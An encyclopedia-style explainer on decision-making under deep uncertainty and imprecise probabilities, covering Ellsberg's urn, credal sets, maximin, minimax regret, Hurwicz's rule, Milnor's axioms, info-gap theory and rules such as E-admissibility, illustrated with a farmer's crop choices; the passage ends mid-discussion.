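# Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty and Imprecise Probabilities

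## What is a decision without reliable probabilities?

Decision theory is the study of how people and organisations choose, and how they ought to choose, when the result of an act depends on facts they do not know. The standard theory requires a probability for each way the world may turn out. Often no reliable probabilities are available, and decision-making under deep uncertainty is the field that studies such choices. One of its main tools is imprecise probability, a family of models in which a credence (a degree of belief) can be a range or a set of numbers instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses of these models in statistics, economics, engineering, computer science and physics. Its opening example is the chance that the world's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, where it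 is hard to justify an answer of 0.75 over one of 0.7497.

### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something one can choose, a state is a way the world may turn out, and an outcome is what results from an act and a state together. For example, a farmer must sow before knowing how much rain will fall. In the table below, the rows are the farmer's acts and the columns are the states.

| | Wet season | Dry season |
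|---|---|---|
| Sow wheat | 100 | 20 |
| Sow millet | 60 | 50 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the farmer. They need not track money exactly, since a loss that costs the farmer the land may be far worse than an equal gain is good. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(act, state)

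Suppose the farmer estimates from rainfall records that the chance of a wet season is 0.6. Wheat then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and millet has 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56, so under the theory the farmer should choose wheat. The two crops have equal expected utility when the chance of a wet season is 3/7, or about 0.43, and millet is better below that. The farmer therefore does not need an exact probability if the true figure is clearly above or below 0.43. If the climate has shifted and the old records are a poor guide to next year, the farmer may not know even which side of 0.43 the true figure is on.

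### Can every uncertainty become a probability?

The economist Frank Knight thought that many business choices are of this harder kind. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. We can calculate the chances of a dice roll from the shape of the die, and the chance of a house fire from past fires among similar houses, which is how insurers set their prices. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only form an estimate, because the decision is close to unique and there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight needed the distinction for a theory of profit. Firms can pool or insure against measurable risks, so competition should eliminate any profit from bearing them, and the remaining profit must come from unmeasurable uncertainty.

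Yet Knight wrote that in a single isolated case, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. His example was an urn of red and black balls. Someone who knows only that both colours are present would have to bet as if the chances were equal, even if the urn in fact holds three red balls for every black one. This fits poorly with his remark in the same book that action depends as much on one's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is.

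In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from its weight, which depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes illustrated this with an urn. If it holds black and white balls in equal numbers, the probability of drawing white is 1/2. If the proportion is unknown and each ball is as likely to be black as white, the probability is still 1/2, but the argument for it has less weight. Keynes found it plausible that weight should affect what one does, but he could not think of a clear example and doubted that the idea had much practical significance.

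In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage inferred a person's probabilities from their preferences. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads must think the probability of rain is above 1/2, and further comparisons narrow the figure down. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, exactly one probability distribution fits them, and the person chooses as though maximising expected utility with it. He meant the postulates as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet, not as a description of behaviour. If Savage is right, Knight's manufacturer has a probability of success as long as his preferences are coherent, whether or not he can state it.

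Much depends on one of the postulates, usually called the sure-thing principle. This principle, which sounds hard to deny, is that when two acts lead to the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, found a case in which many people do deny it. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion the chooser doesn't know. One ball is drawn at random, and each of four bets pays one unit or nothing depending on the ball's colour.

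| Bet | Pays 1 on | Pays 0 on |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | blue, yellow |
| II | blue | red, yellow |
| III | red, yellow | blue |
| IV | blue, yellow | red |

The chooser picks between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. A common pattern is to prefer I to II and IV to III, though experimenters dispute how common it is. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and bet IV on exactly 60, whereas bet II could win on any number from 0 to 60 and bet III on any number from 30 to 90. Ambiguity means that the odds are unknown or only partly known, and a person who prefers a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds is ambiguity averse.

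No single probability distribution can produce this pattern. Write r, b and y for the chooser's probabilities of red, blue and yellow. Preferring I to II requires

r > b.

Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides leaves

b > r.

The two cannot both hold. The proof does not use the fact that r is 1/3, and changing the utility of the prize does not remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same prize.

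Bets III and IV are bets I and II with yellow paying 1 instead of 0. Because yellow pays the same within each pair, the sure-thing principle forbids the switch in preference. The switch is still understandable, because the new payoff changes how much the chooser knows about the odds of each bet. Adding yellow to blue turns an unknown number of winning balls into exactly 60, while adding yellow to red turns a known 30 into an unknown number.

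*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes the people who chose this way as deliberate and orderly, and says they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. Savage himself made the same choices, which violate his own axioms, when Ellsberg presented him with the bets.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against preferring bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Suppose option A gives you bet I if a fair coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails, while option B gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Anyone with those preferences should, it seems, prefer A. But whichever ball is drawn, both options win with probability 1/2, so neither is better. The argument is good, but it assumes that someone who prefers each part of a package must also prefer the package. Bet II wins with probability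 b and bet III with probability 1 − b, so an even mixture of them wins half the time whatever b is. The coin therefore removes the ambiguity that the chooser wanted to avoid, so Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem.

Another defence of precise probabilities attributes the preference for known odds to suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage. This may well explain some of the choices, but it would not explain why someone who trusts the experimenter completely would still prefer known odds.

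### Credal sets and the range of expected values

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that represents an agent's beliefs. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, blue some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. Each distribution in the set gives a bet an expected value. The smallest of these values is the bet's lower expectation, and the largest is its upper expectation.

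| Bet | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who ranks bets by their lower expectation will choose I over II and IV over III, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Other rules for choosing with a credal set lead to different choices. The set also contains more information than the separate probability ranges for each color. Every distribution in it gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3. Blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, so adding the ends of their ranges would give an interval from 0 to 4/3, which includes impossible values above 1.

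A range of credences can reflect what Keynes called the weight of evidence. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses warrants a credence of 1/2 or very close to it, while an untested coin of unknown bias might warrant the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise credences reply that they can also represent this difference, through how a person's credence would change on seeing more tosses. Suppose that someone starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One head moves the credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. After fifty heads in a hundred tosses, one more head moves it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. This reply accounts for the difference in belief, but it doesn't explain why someone would prefer to bet on the tested coin, which was the original question, because a single bet at even odds has the same expected value for both coins. The imprecise model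 has a gap too, because the width of the range is a poor measure of weight. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias supply plenty of evidence and still leave the range wide.

Credal sets also allow a chooser to suspend judgement. A precise chooser who cares only about expected value must always be willing to either buy or sell a bet at a given price, because if buying has a negative expected value, selling has a positive one. Suppose a bet costs 1/2 and pays 1 if the ball is blue. Across the credal set, the buyer's expected gain ranges from −1/2 to +1/6 and the seller's from −1/6 to +1/2, so a chooser with this credal set can reasonably decline both.

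Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, which is different from ranking them equal. If someone considered bets I and II exactly equal, adding a hundredth of a unit to bet I would make them prefer it. But if the bets are unranked because bet II is worth anything from 0 to 2/3, raising bet I from 0.333 to 0.343 still leaves them unranked.

### A hidden number, or no number at all

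Someone who cannot say how probable an event is may have a precise credence, say 0.3, that they cannot identify by introspection. Or they may have no precise credence, because their evidence does not determine one and their belief is no more precise than their evidence. Neither person can give a number when asked, but the philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing the two cases and called a credence indeterminate only in the second.

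The urn helps to separate them. Suppose the chooser has a hidden probability for blue and acts on it. If it is 0.2, she prefers I to II, but she also prefers III, worth 0.8, to IV, worth 0.67. If it is 0.5, she prefers II and IV. If it is exactly 1/3, she is indifferent both times. No hidden probability would make her prefer both I and IV, the choices in Ellsberg's example. So, as the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out, a credal set makes these choices rational only if the chooser's credence really is indeterminate. This does not show that people who choose this way are rational, since a critic can still say that they hold a precise credence and fail to act on it.

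Imprecise probabilities also arise outside urn experiments. Suppose a planner knows that the probability of a drought is exactly 0.6 and that of a fall in crop prices is exactly 0.7, but knows nothing about how the two events are related. The probability of both happening can then be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and picking one figure in that range means assuming a relationship for which the planner has no evidence.

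### Deep uncertainty and unawareness

Outside the laboratory, the probabilities are seldom the only thing in doubt. Deep uncertainty, in the definition on RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* page, exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main forces in a system are related;
- the probability distributions for its key variables;
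- how to value the possible outcomes.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how to model the system, what probabilities to assign to its key parameters, or how to value the outcomes. Their example is sustainable development, which involves all three problems. The third is separate from probability, since two officials may agree on the chance of every flood and still disagree about what a wetland is worth.

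A group can also be deeply uncertain because its members cannot agree on probabilities, even if each member is sure of their own. Averaging their opinions can create beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Their probabilities for the two events together are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The averaged probability of each single event is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4 for the pair. The events are therefore dependent under the averaged probabilities, although both forecasters consider them independent. A credal set that keeps the two opinions separate avoids this.

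If the farmer has good rainfall records, the odds are known and expected utility gives an answer. If there are instead two equally credible forecasts, which put the probability of a wet season at 0.3 and 0.7, the farmer has a credal set. The expected utility of wheat then ranges from 44 to 76 and that of millet from 53 to 57, and which crop is better depends on the forecast. A farmer with no probabilities at all has only the table of outcomes to go on. Ellsberg's chooser has much more information than that. All four of his bets have the same best and worst outcome, so a rule based only on best and worst cases cannot distinguish between them.

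The farmer may also have left something out of the table. Unawareness is not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having only a coarse idea of them. A pest new to the region has no column, and "wet season" may lump together steady rain and a flood at harvest. Knight made a late addition to his list of factors in uncertainty for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement. Widening a credal set does not help with unawareness, because every distribution in it assigns probability only to states already in the table.

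Economists have found unawareness hard to define. On a definition due to Modica and Rustichini, a person is unaware of something if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives a counterexample. An investor is certain that a firm is profitable when it is actually losing money and hiding the loss by fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it is not, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, so the definition counts him as unaware of the possibility that the firm is profitable. Yet he has that possibility in mind. He is overconfident rather than unaware, because an unaware person would not have conceived of the possibility at all.

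The practical problem, according to Steele and Stefansson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), is that people cannot control which contingencies they are aware of at a given time, and any growth in their awareness surprises them. The farmer can suspect that the table is missing a column, and may even keep some seed back because of that suspicion, without being able to write down what belongs in the column.

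## How can one choose with no probabilities at all?

In the farmer's table, wheat is worth 100 in a wet season and 20 in a dry one, while millet is worth 60 in a wet season and 50 in a dry one. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules, most of them around 1950, for choosing from such a table without probabilities.

### Five rules

- Maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald: choose the act whose worst outcome is best.
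- Maximax: choose the act whose best outcome is best.
- Hurwicz's rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz: choose the act with the highest value of α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome). The number α, between 0 and 1, is the chooser's optimism. At 0 the rule is maximin, and at 1 it is maximax.
- Equal weighting, which economists often name after Laplace: treat all states as equally probable and choose the act with the highest average.
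- Minimax regret, from Savage: an act's regret in a state is its shortfall from the best act in that state. Choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

The farmer sows millet under maximin, because its worst outcome is 50 and wheat's is 20. Maximax selects wheat, because its best outcome is 100 and millet's is 60. Hurwicz's rule puts weight α on the best outcome and 1 − α on the worst, so wheat scores 20 + 80α, millet scores 50 + 10α, and wheat wins when α is above 3/7. Equal weighting selects wheat by 60 to 55. Minimax regret also selects wheat, since a farmer who sows it gets at most 30 less than the better crop would have yielded, while one who sows millet can get 40 less.

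Hurwicz's rule does not specify α. A chooser can find her own α by asking what guaranteed payment is as good to her as an act that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other. That act scores α under the rule, so if the guaranteed payment is 3/8, her α is 3/8.

The mathematician John Milnor studied such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that he published in revised form in 1954. His example has four acts and four states:

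| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst | Best | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Equal weighting selects A and maximin selects B. Hurwicz's rule gives the four acts 2α, 1, 4α and 3α, so it selects C when α is above 1/4 and B when α is below it. The best available outcomes in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1. D falls short of each by 1, so minimax regret selects D. No act is at least as good as another in every state, so the choice depends entirely on the rule.

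### What is wrong with each rule

Suppose one act pays 0 or 100 depending on the state, and another pays 1 in both. Maximin selects the certain 1, and would still do so if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Such caution makes sense against an opponent who can choose the state to hurt you, but that reason doesn't apply to a farmer facing uncertain weather.

A payment that does not depend on the choice can also change what maximin recommends. Suppose the government announces that in a dry season it will give every farmer 60, whatever they sowed. Wheat is now worth 80 in a dry season and 100 otherwise, and millet is worth 110 in a dry season and 60 otherwise. Wheat's worst outcome is 80 and millet's is 60, so a farmer who follows maximin switches to wheat, although the difference between the two crops in each season is the same as before. A defender of maximin can answer that the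 payment has changed which season the farmer has to fear. This is the same dispute as the one over Ellsberg's urn, where a common payment for yellow changed people's choices.

Savage offered minimax regret as an improvement, and it does avoid both problems. In the first case the certain 1 has a largest regret of 99, and the gamble has a largest regret of 1. The drought payment leaves every regret unchanged because it raises both crops equally. But regret depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose a farmer can sow barley or oats, and a merchant then offers maize as well:

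| Crop | Wet | Dry | Largest regret without maize | Largest regret with maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 0 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Oats | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Maize | 13 | 0 | | 10 |

The farmer chooses barley when maize is unavailable but switches to oats when maize is available, without ever sowing the maize. Switching like this is sometimes sensible. A diner might change an order from fish to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails, because snails are a sign of a good kitchen. But the merchant's maize carries no information about the rain, so I think the objection stands for anyone who wants a ranking of two crops to depend only on those two crops.

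Comparing acts two at a time doesn't fix the regret rule, because the rankings can form a cycle. If acts A, B and C are worth (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) in three states, pairwise regret ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. The statistician Herman Chernoff, who pressed the menu objection, also doubted that utility differences measure regret, since a fall from 5 to 3 may not matter as much as a fall from 11 to 9.

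Equal weighting has a different problem. Its answer depends on how the chooser divides up the states. With "wet" and "dry" as the states, wheat averages 60 and millet 55. The farmer could instead split "dry" into "dry with a hot spring" and "dry with a cool spring", even if the spring makes no difference to either crop. Wheat would then average (100 + 20 + 20)/3, or about 47, and millet about 53. Under equal weighting the farmer should now sow millet, although nothing about the crops or the weather has changed.

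The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose a lorry takes between one and two hours to cover 100 km. If every journey time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed between 50 and 100 km/h is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. The usual defence is that one should choose a division whose parts seem equally likely. That's good advice, but a farmer who can follow it already has a view about probabilities.

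Hurwicz's rule uses only an act's best and worst outcomes. Suppose one act pays 0 in the first of a hundred states and 1 in the other 99, while another pays 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. The rule ranks them equally for every α. It can also fail to favour an act that is never worse than another and sometimes better, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a post on the mathematical philosophy blog M-Phi, points out. For example, an act worth (0, 1, 10) ties with one worth (0, 9, 10), since both have the same extremes.

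This is less arbitrary than it looks, because Hurwicz derived it from assumptions that seem mild. M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs the argument, which is short:

1. If only the outcomes matter and not which state brings them, then (0, 10) and (10, 0) are equally good.
2. If it makes no difference whether a state is divided in two, then dividing the second state shows that (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) are equally good.
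3. By the assumption in step 1, (10, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good.
4. An act worth (0, n, 10), with n between 0 and 10, is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), so it is as good as both, whatever n is.

Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject one of the assumptions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects the one about dividing states, and so does a post on the blog M-Phi. The post instead proposes giving one weight to the worst outcome, another to the second worst, and so on up to the best. If every weight is above zero, an improvement to a middle outcome always counts. Equal weighting and maximin are special cases of this rule, the first with all weights the same and the second with all the weight on the worst outcome. But the number of states matters again under this rule, so dividing spring into hot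 and cool could once more change the farmer's choice of crop.

### Milnor's axioms

Milnor asked whether some better rule could escape all of these problems. He listed ten conditions that a reasonable rule might meet. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule, equal weighting and minimax regret all meet six of them, for example that the rule must rank all the acts, that the labels on acts and states don't matter (symmetry), and that an act that is better in every state ranks higher (strong domination). The disagreement is over the other four:

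- Row adjunction: adding a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every act's outcome in one state does not change the ranking.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing state does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two acts rank equal, tossing a coin to decide between them is no worse than choosing either.

| Rule | Row adjunction | Column linearity | Column duplication | Convexity |
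|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hurwicz, α above 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | no | yes | yes | yes |

Convexity fails, for example, when α is 3/4 and two acts are worth (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both score 3/4, but a fair coin toss between them is worth (1/2, 1/2, 0) in expected utility and scores only 3/8, even though it always ends in one of the two acts.

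No rule can meet all ten conditions. In a small example that shows why, act G is worth (0, 6) and act H is worth (3, 3) across two states. By column linearity, subtracting 3 from both acts in the second state leaves their ranking unchanged and gives (0, 3) and (3, 0). These differ only in the labels of the states, so by symmetry they rank equal, and so do G and H. Adding a copy of the first state turns G into (0, 0, 6) and H into (3, 3, 3), and by column duplication they should still rank equal.

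But we can also compare G with an act worth (2, 2, 2). Subtracting 2 from both in the third state leaves (0, 0, 4) and (2, 2, 0). Symmetry and row adjunction let us replace (2, 2, 0) with its rearrangement (0, 2, 2). Subtracting 2 in the third state again leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0), which rank equal by symmetry. So G is exactly as good as (2, 2, 2). H is worth 3 in every state, so it is better than G, which contradicts the earlier result that they are equal.

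The economist Eric Maskin restates Milnor's results in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979). Equal weighting is the only rule that ranks all acts and satisfies symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. If we require column duplication instead of column linearity, and add two technical conditions (small changes in outcomes never cause jumps in the ranking, and the scale of the utilities doesn't matter), only Hurwicz's rules remain. If we then replace the condition about scale with convexity, only maximin remains.

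Which condition to give up depends on what kind of ignorance the chooser is in. Column duplication is the condition most closely tied to ignorance, because it means that a state doesn't become more probable when we notice that it has two parts. I expect few real choosers are this ignorant. Most farmers think that "some kind of dry season" is at least as likely as "a dry season with a hot spring", and would want their choice to reflect that. Symmetry is also more demanding than it sounds, because it treats wheat as equivalent to an imaginary crop that yields 100 in a drought and 20 in the rain. If no such crop is possible, the axioms no longer single out maximin.

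### Maximin and justice

The best-known argument over maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would reason by maximin and so would arrange inequalities to benefit the worst off. He gave three reasons: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the other options might have outcomes that no one could accept.

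John Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, thought that people in this position should assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose the society with the highest average utility. In a 1975 article he argued that maximin is absurd in ordinary life. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of accepting is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin the person stays in New York.

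Rawls defended maximin only for choosing the basic institutions of a society, not as a general rule. Harsanyi's traveller also doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using it, because the traveller knows roughly how rarely planes crash and cares a great deal about the better job. The example shows that maximin is a bad general rule but does little to refute Rawls.

However, if gains above a guaranteed minimum are worth almost nothing and falling below it would be terrible, as Rawls's second and third conditions require, maximising expected utility would usually favour the guaranteed minimum too, even without maximin. Harsanyi's equal weighting is also easier to justify here than it was for the farmer, because a society is already divided into persons, whereas a dry season can be divided up in many ways.

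Another argument for maximin applies when outcomes can be ranked but the differences between them can't be measured. Averages and regrets depend on those differences, but Maskin assumes only that the chooser can rank the outcomes from best to worst. He also requires that the rule never select an act that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and that it ignore states in which all the acts do equally well. Together with symmetry and a consistent ranking, these conditions leave only maximin and maximax, each with a tie-break that compares the second-worst (or second-best) outcomes when the worst (or best) are equal, then the third, and so on. Requiring the chooser to be pessimistic at least once rules out maximax. Maskin proved this by treating each state as a person in a society, so the result also applies to Rawls's question. It supports maximin where people can say which of two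 lives is better but not by how much.

### Regret in medicine

The econometrician Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medical decisions, where the evidence often leaves a range of possible success rates. Suppose that 100 patients try a new drug, of whom 40 recover, 20 don't, and 40 drop out before anyone records the result. Without assumptions about the people who dropped out, the recovery rate among the 100 could be anything from 40% to 80%. The old drug cures 50%. (I leave aside the further uncertainty from the small sample.)

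Under maximin every future patient gets the old drug, because 40% is less than 50%. This would be true even if the range were 49% to 99%. Under minimax regret the answer is to use both drugs. If a share s of patients gets the new drug, the largest regret is whichever is greater of these two:

- (1 − s) × 0.30, if the new drug cures 80%;
- s × 0.10, if the new drug cures 40%.

The two regrets are equal at s = 0.75, where each is 0.075. The largest regret is 0.10 if everyone gets the new drug and 0.30 if everyone gets the old one. Manski recommends this kind of diversification partly because it limits the damage from a mistake and partly because the results from both groups show which drug is better. The drawback is that similar patients get different treatments, which many doctors and patients would find hard to accept.

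Jörg Stoye found that in small trials, minimax regret often comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better, though the two methods can differ a lot when samples are very small. This is an advantage over maximin, under which the trial may have no effect on the choice. If both treatments could fail for everyone, every way of using the data has the same worst outcome. But Stoye also found that, without assumptions linking different kinds of patient, minimax regret uses only the data from patients exactly like the one to be treated. If the doctor records enough details about each patient, there will be no such data, and the trial will not affect the choice under minimax regret either. Policy planners also use regret to compare plans across many scenarios.

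### Info-gap decision theory

The rules so far assume that the chooser can list the states. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory for people who have a best estimate of some quantity but don't know how wrong it might be. Conservation biologists have used it, for example, to rank ways of saving the Sumatran rhino.

The theory has three parts. There is a best estimate û of the unknown quantity u. Around it is a family of nested sets U(h, û), which contain only û when h is 0 and grow without limit as h increases. Finally, there is a level of performance r\* that the chooser requires. The robustness of an act d is the largest h for which the act still performs well enough everywhere in the set. In the formula given by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, with h in place of his α,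 it is

robustness(d) = max { h ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r\* for all u in U(h, û) }

where r(d, u) is how well d does if the true value is u. The chooser takes the act with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the farmer's best estimate of rainfall is 600 mm. At that level wheat is worth 60 and millet 55. Each extra 100 mm adds 20 to wheat and 2.5 to millet, and each 100 mm less subtracts the same. If the farmer needs at least 45 to keep the farm, wheat is good enough down to 525 mm and millet down to 200 mm. Their robustness is therefore 75 mm and 400 mm, and the farmer should sow millet. If the farmer needs 57, wheat has a robustness of 15 mm, and millet falls short even if the estimate is right. The best crop therefore depends on how much the farmer needs, and people often know their needs better than the odds.

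Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap for years. One of his charges is that it is only maximin under another name. To see why, define a new payoff φ, which equals h if r(d, u) ≥ r\* and 0 otherwise. Then

robustness(d) = max over h of [ min over u in U(h, û) of φ(d, h, u) ]

The smallest φ is h if d performs well enough everywhere in the set, and 0 if it fails anywhere. The largest of these minimum values is d's robustness, the largest h at which d never fails. Choosing the act and h together is therefore a maximin problem.

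Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) quotes Ben-Haim as saying that info-gap is related to min-max methods but is "not a worst-case analysis", because one cannot know what the worst case is and shouldn't base a policy on guesses about it. He says it comes closest to such methods in choosing an act for which the bad events are as far away as possible.

The rewriting is correct, so info-gap is a kind of maximin and not a wholly new sort of decision theory. But the payoff in the rewritten problem is the size of the set, not the value of the harvest. Ordinary maximin over rainfall from, say, 200 to 1,000 mm would always favour millet, whereas info-gap favours wheat for a farmer who needs 57. The rewriting therefore doesn't show that info-gap gives bad advice.

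The other, more serious charge comes from Sniedovich, who objects in *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* to methods that promise reliable results from estimates their users know to be poor. Robustness measures only how far one can move from the estimate before something goes wrong, not what happens beyond that point. Suppose the estimate is 600 mm of rain. Sorghum yields too little only between 630 and 650 mm, because a fungus thrives there, and rye yields enough only between 550 and 650 mm. Sorghum's robustness is 30 and rye's is 50, so by this measure the farmer should sow rye. Yet if rainfall could be anything from 200 to 1,000 mm, sorghum fails over only 20 mm of that range, while rye fails over 700 mm.

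Ben-Haim's partial defence is a set of theorems about when choosing for robustness also improves the probability of meeting the requirement. In the wheat and millet example, a farmer who needs 45 succeeds with wheat above 525 mm and with millet above 200 mm. Millet succeeds whenever wheat does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the true probabilities are, and a bad estimate does no harm. But sorghum and rye each succeed in some conditions where the other fails. Sniedovich's objection applies to choices like this, which I suspect are common in problems with many unknown quantities. Where one act succeeds whenever the other does, the farmer could see that directly and would not need the estimate.

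Independent reviewers have also criticized info-gap. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), Hayes, Barry and colleagues warned ecologists against using the method by default, and asked anyone who uses it to explain why it should work for their problem. They also object, in a passage that Sniedovich reproduces in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), that its users appeal to plausibility in an ad hoc way that conflicts with the theory's premise. I think this second objection is the strongest point against info-gap. It makes sense to care most about values near the estimate if they are more likely to be true than distant ones, but the theory is meant for people who can't say that. A farmer who believes 600 mm is more likely than 200 mm has some information about probabilities, and could put it into a credal set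 and use a rule such as Gamma-maximin, which compares acts by their lower expectations.

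## How can one choose with a range of probabilities?

Suppose the farmer with two conflicting forecasts, 0.3 and 0.7 for a wet season, treats every figure in between as possible too. A merchant offers the farmer a choice of four contracts. If p is the probability of a wet season, they are worth:

| Contract | Pays if wet | Pays if dry | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
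| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | 2 | 6 |

A farmer who knew p would sign A if p was above 0.5 and B if it was below. Here p could be on either side of 0.5.

### Five rules for a credal set

Write V(X, p) for the expected value of act X at probability p, L(X) for its lower expectation and U(X) for its upper expectation.

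- Interval dominance: reject X if some act Y has L(Y) > U(X).
- Maximality: reject X if some single act Y has V(Y, p) > V(X, p) for every p in the credal set.
- E-admissibility: permit X only if there is a p in the credal set at which V(X, p) ≥ V(Y, p) for every act Y.
- Gamma-maximin: choose the act with the largest L(X).
- Gamma-maximax: choose the act with the largest U(X).

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s, and the statistician Peter Walley developed maximality in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea as maximality when he distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. He illustrated the difference with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Neither haystack is optimal, but both are maximal,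 and eating either is better than starving.

| Rule | Contracts permitted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | A, B, C, E | The best lower expectation is 4, and every contract has an upper expectation of at least 4 |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A is worth 1 more than E at every p |
| E-admissibility | A, B | C is worth less than A or B at every p |
| Gamma-maximin | C | Its lower expectation is 4, against 3, 3 and 2 |
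| Gamma-maximax | A, B | Their upper expectation is 7, against 6 and 4 |

Interval dominance is too weak here. Contract A pays 1 more than E whatever the weather, so nobody should sign E. Interval dominance permits E because the two contracts' ranges overlap, but the overlap comes from comparing A at p = 0.3 with E at p = 0.7, and the season has only one p. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) avoids this case by first removing any act that another act matches or beats in every state. That step would not remove a contract paying 11 if wet and −3 if dry, since it pays more than A in a wet season. A is still worth more at every p in the range, by 3 − 4p, which is at least 0.2. Maximality therefore excludes the new contract, while interval dominance keeps it because it could be worth as much as 6.8.

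The disagreement over C is harder. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture a credal set as a committee of experts, each with a precise probability. An act is E-admissible if at least one member ranks it first. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one member, not necessarily the same one each time, thinks it is no worse than that rival. A member with p = 0.3 prefers C to A, and a member with p = 0.7 prefers C to B, but no member ranks C first.

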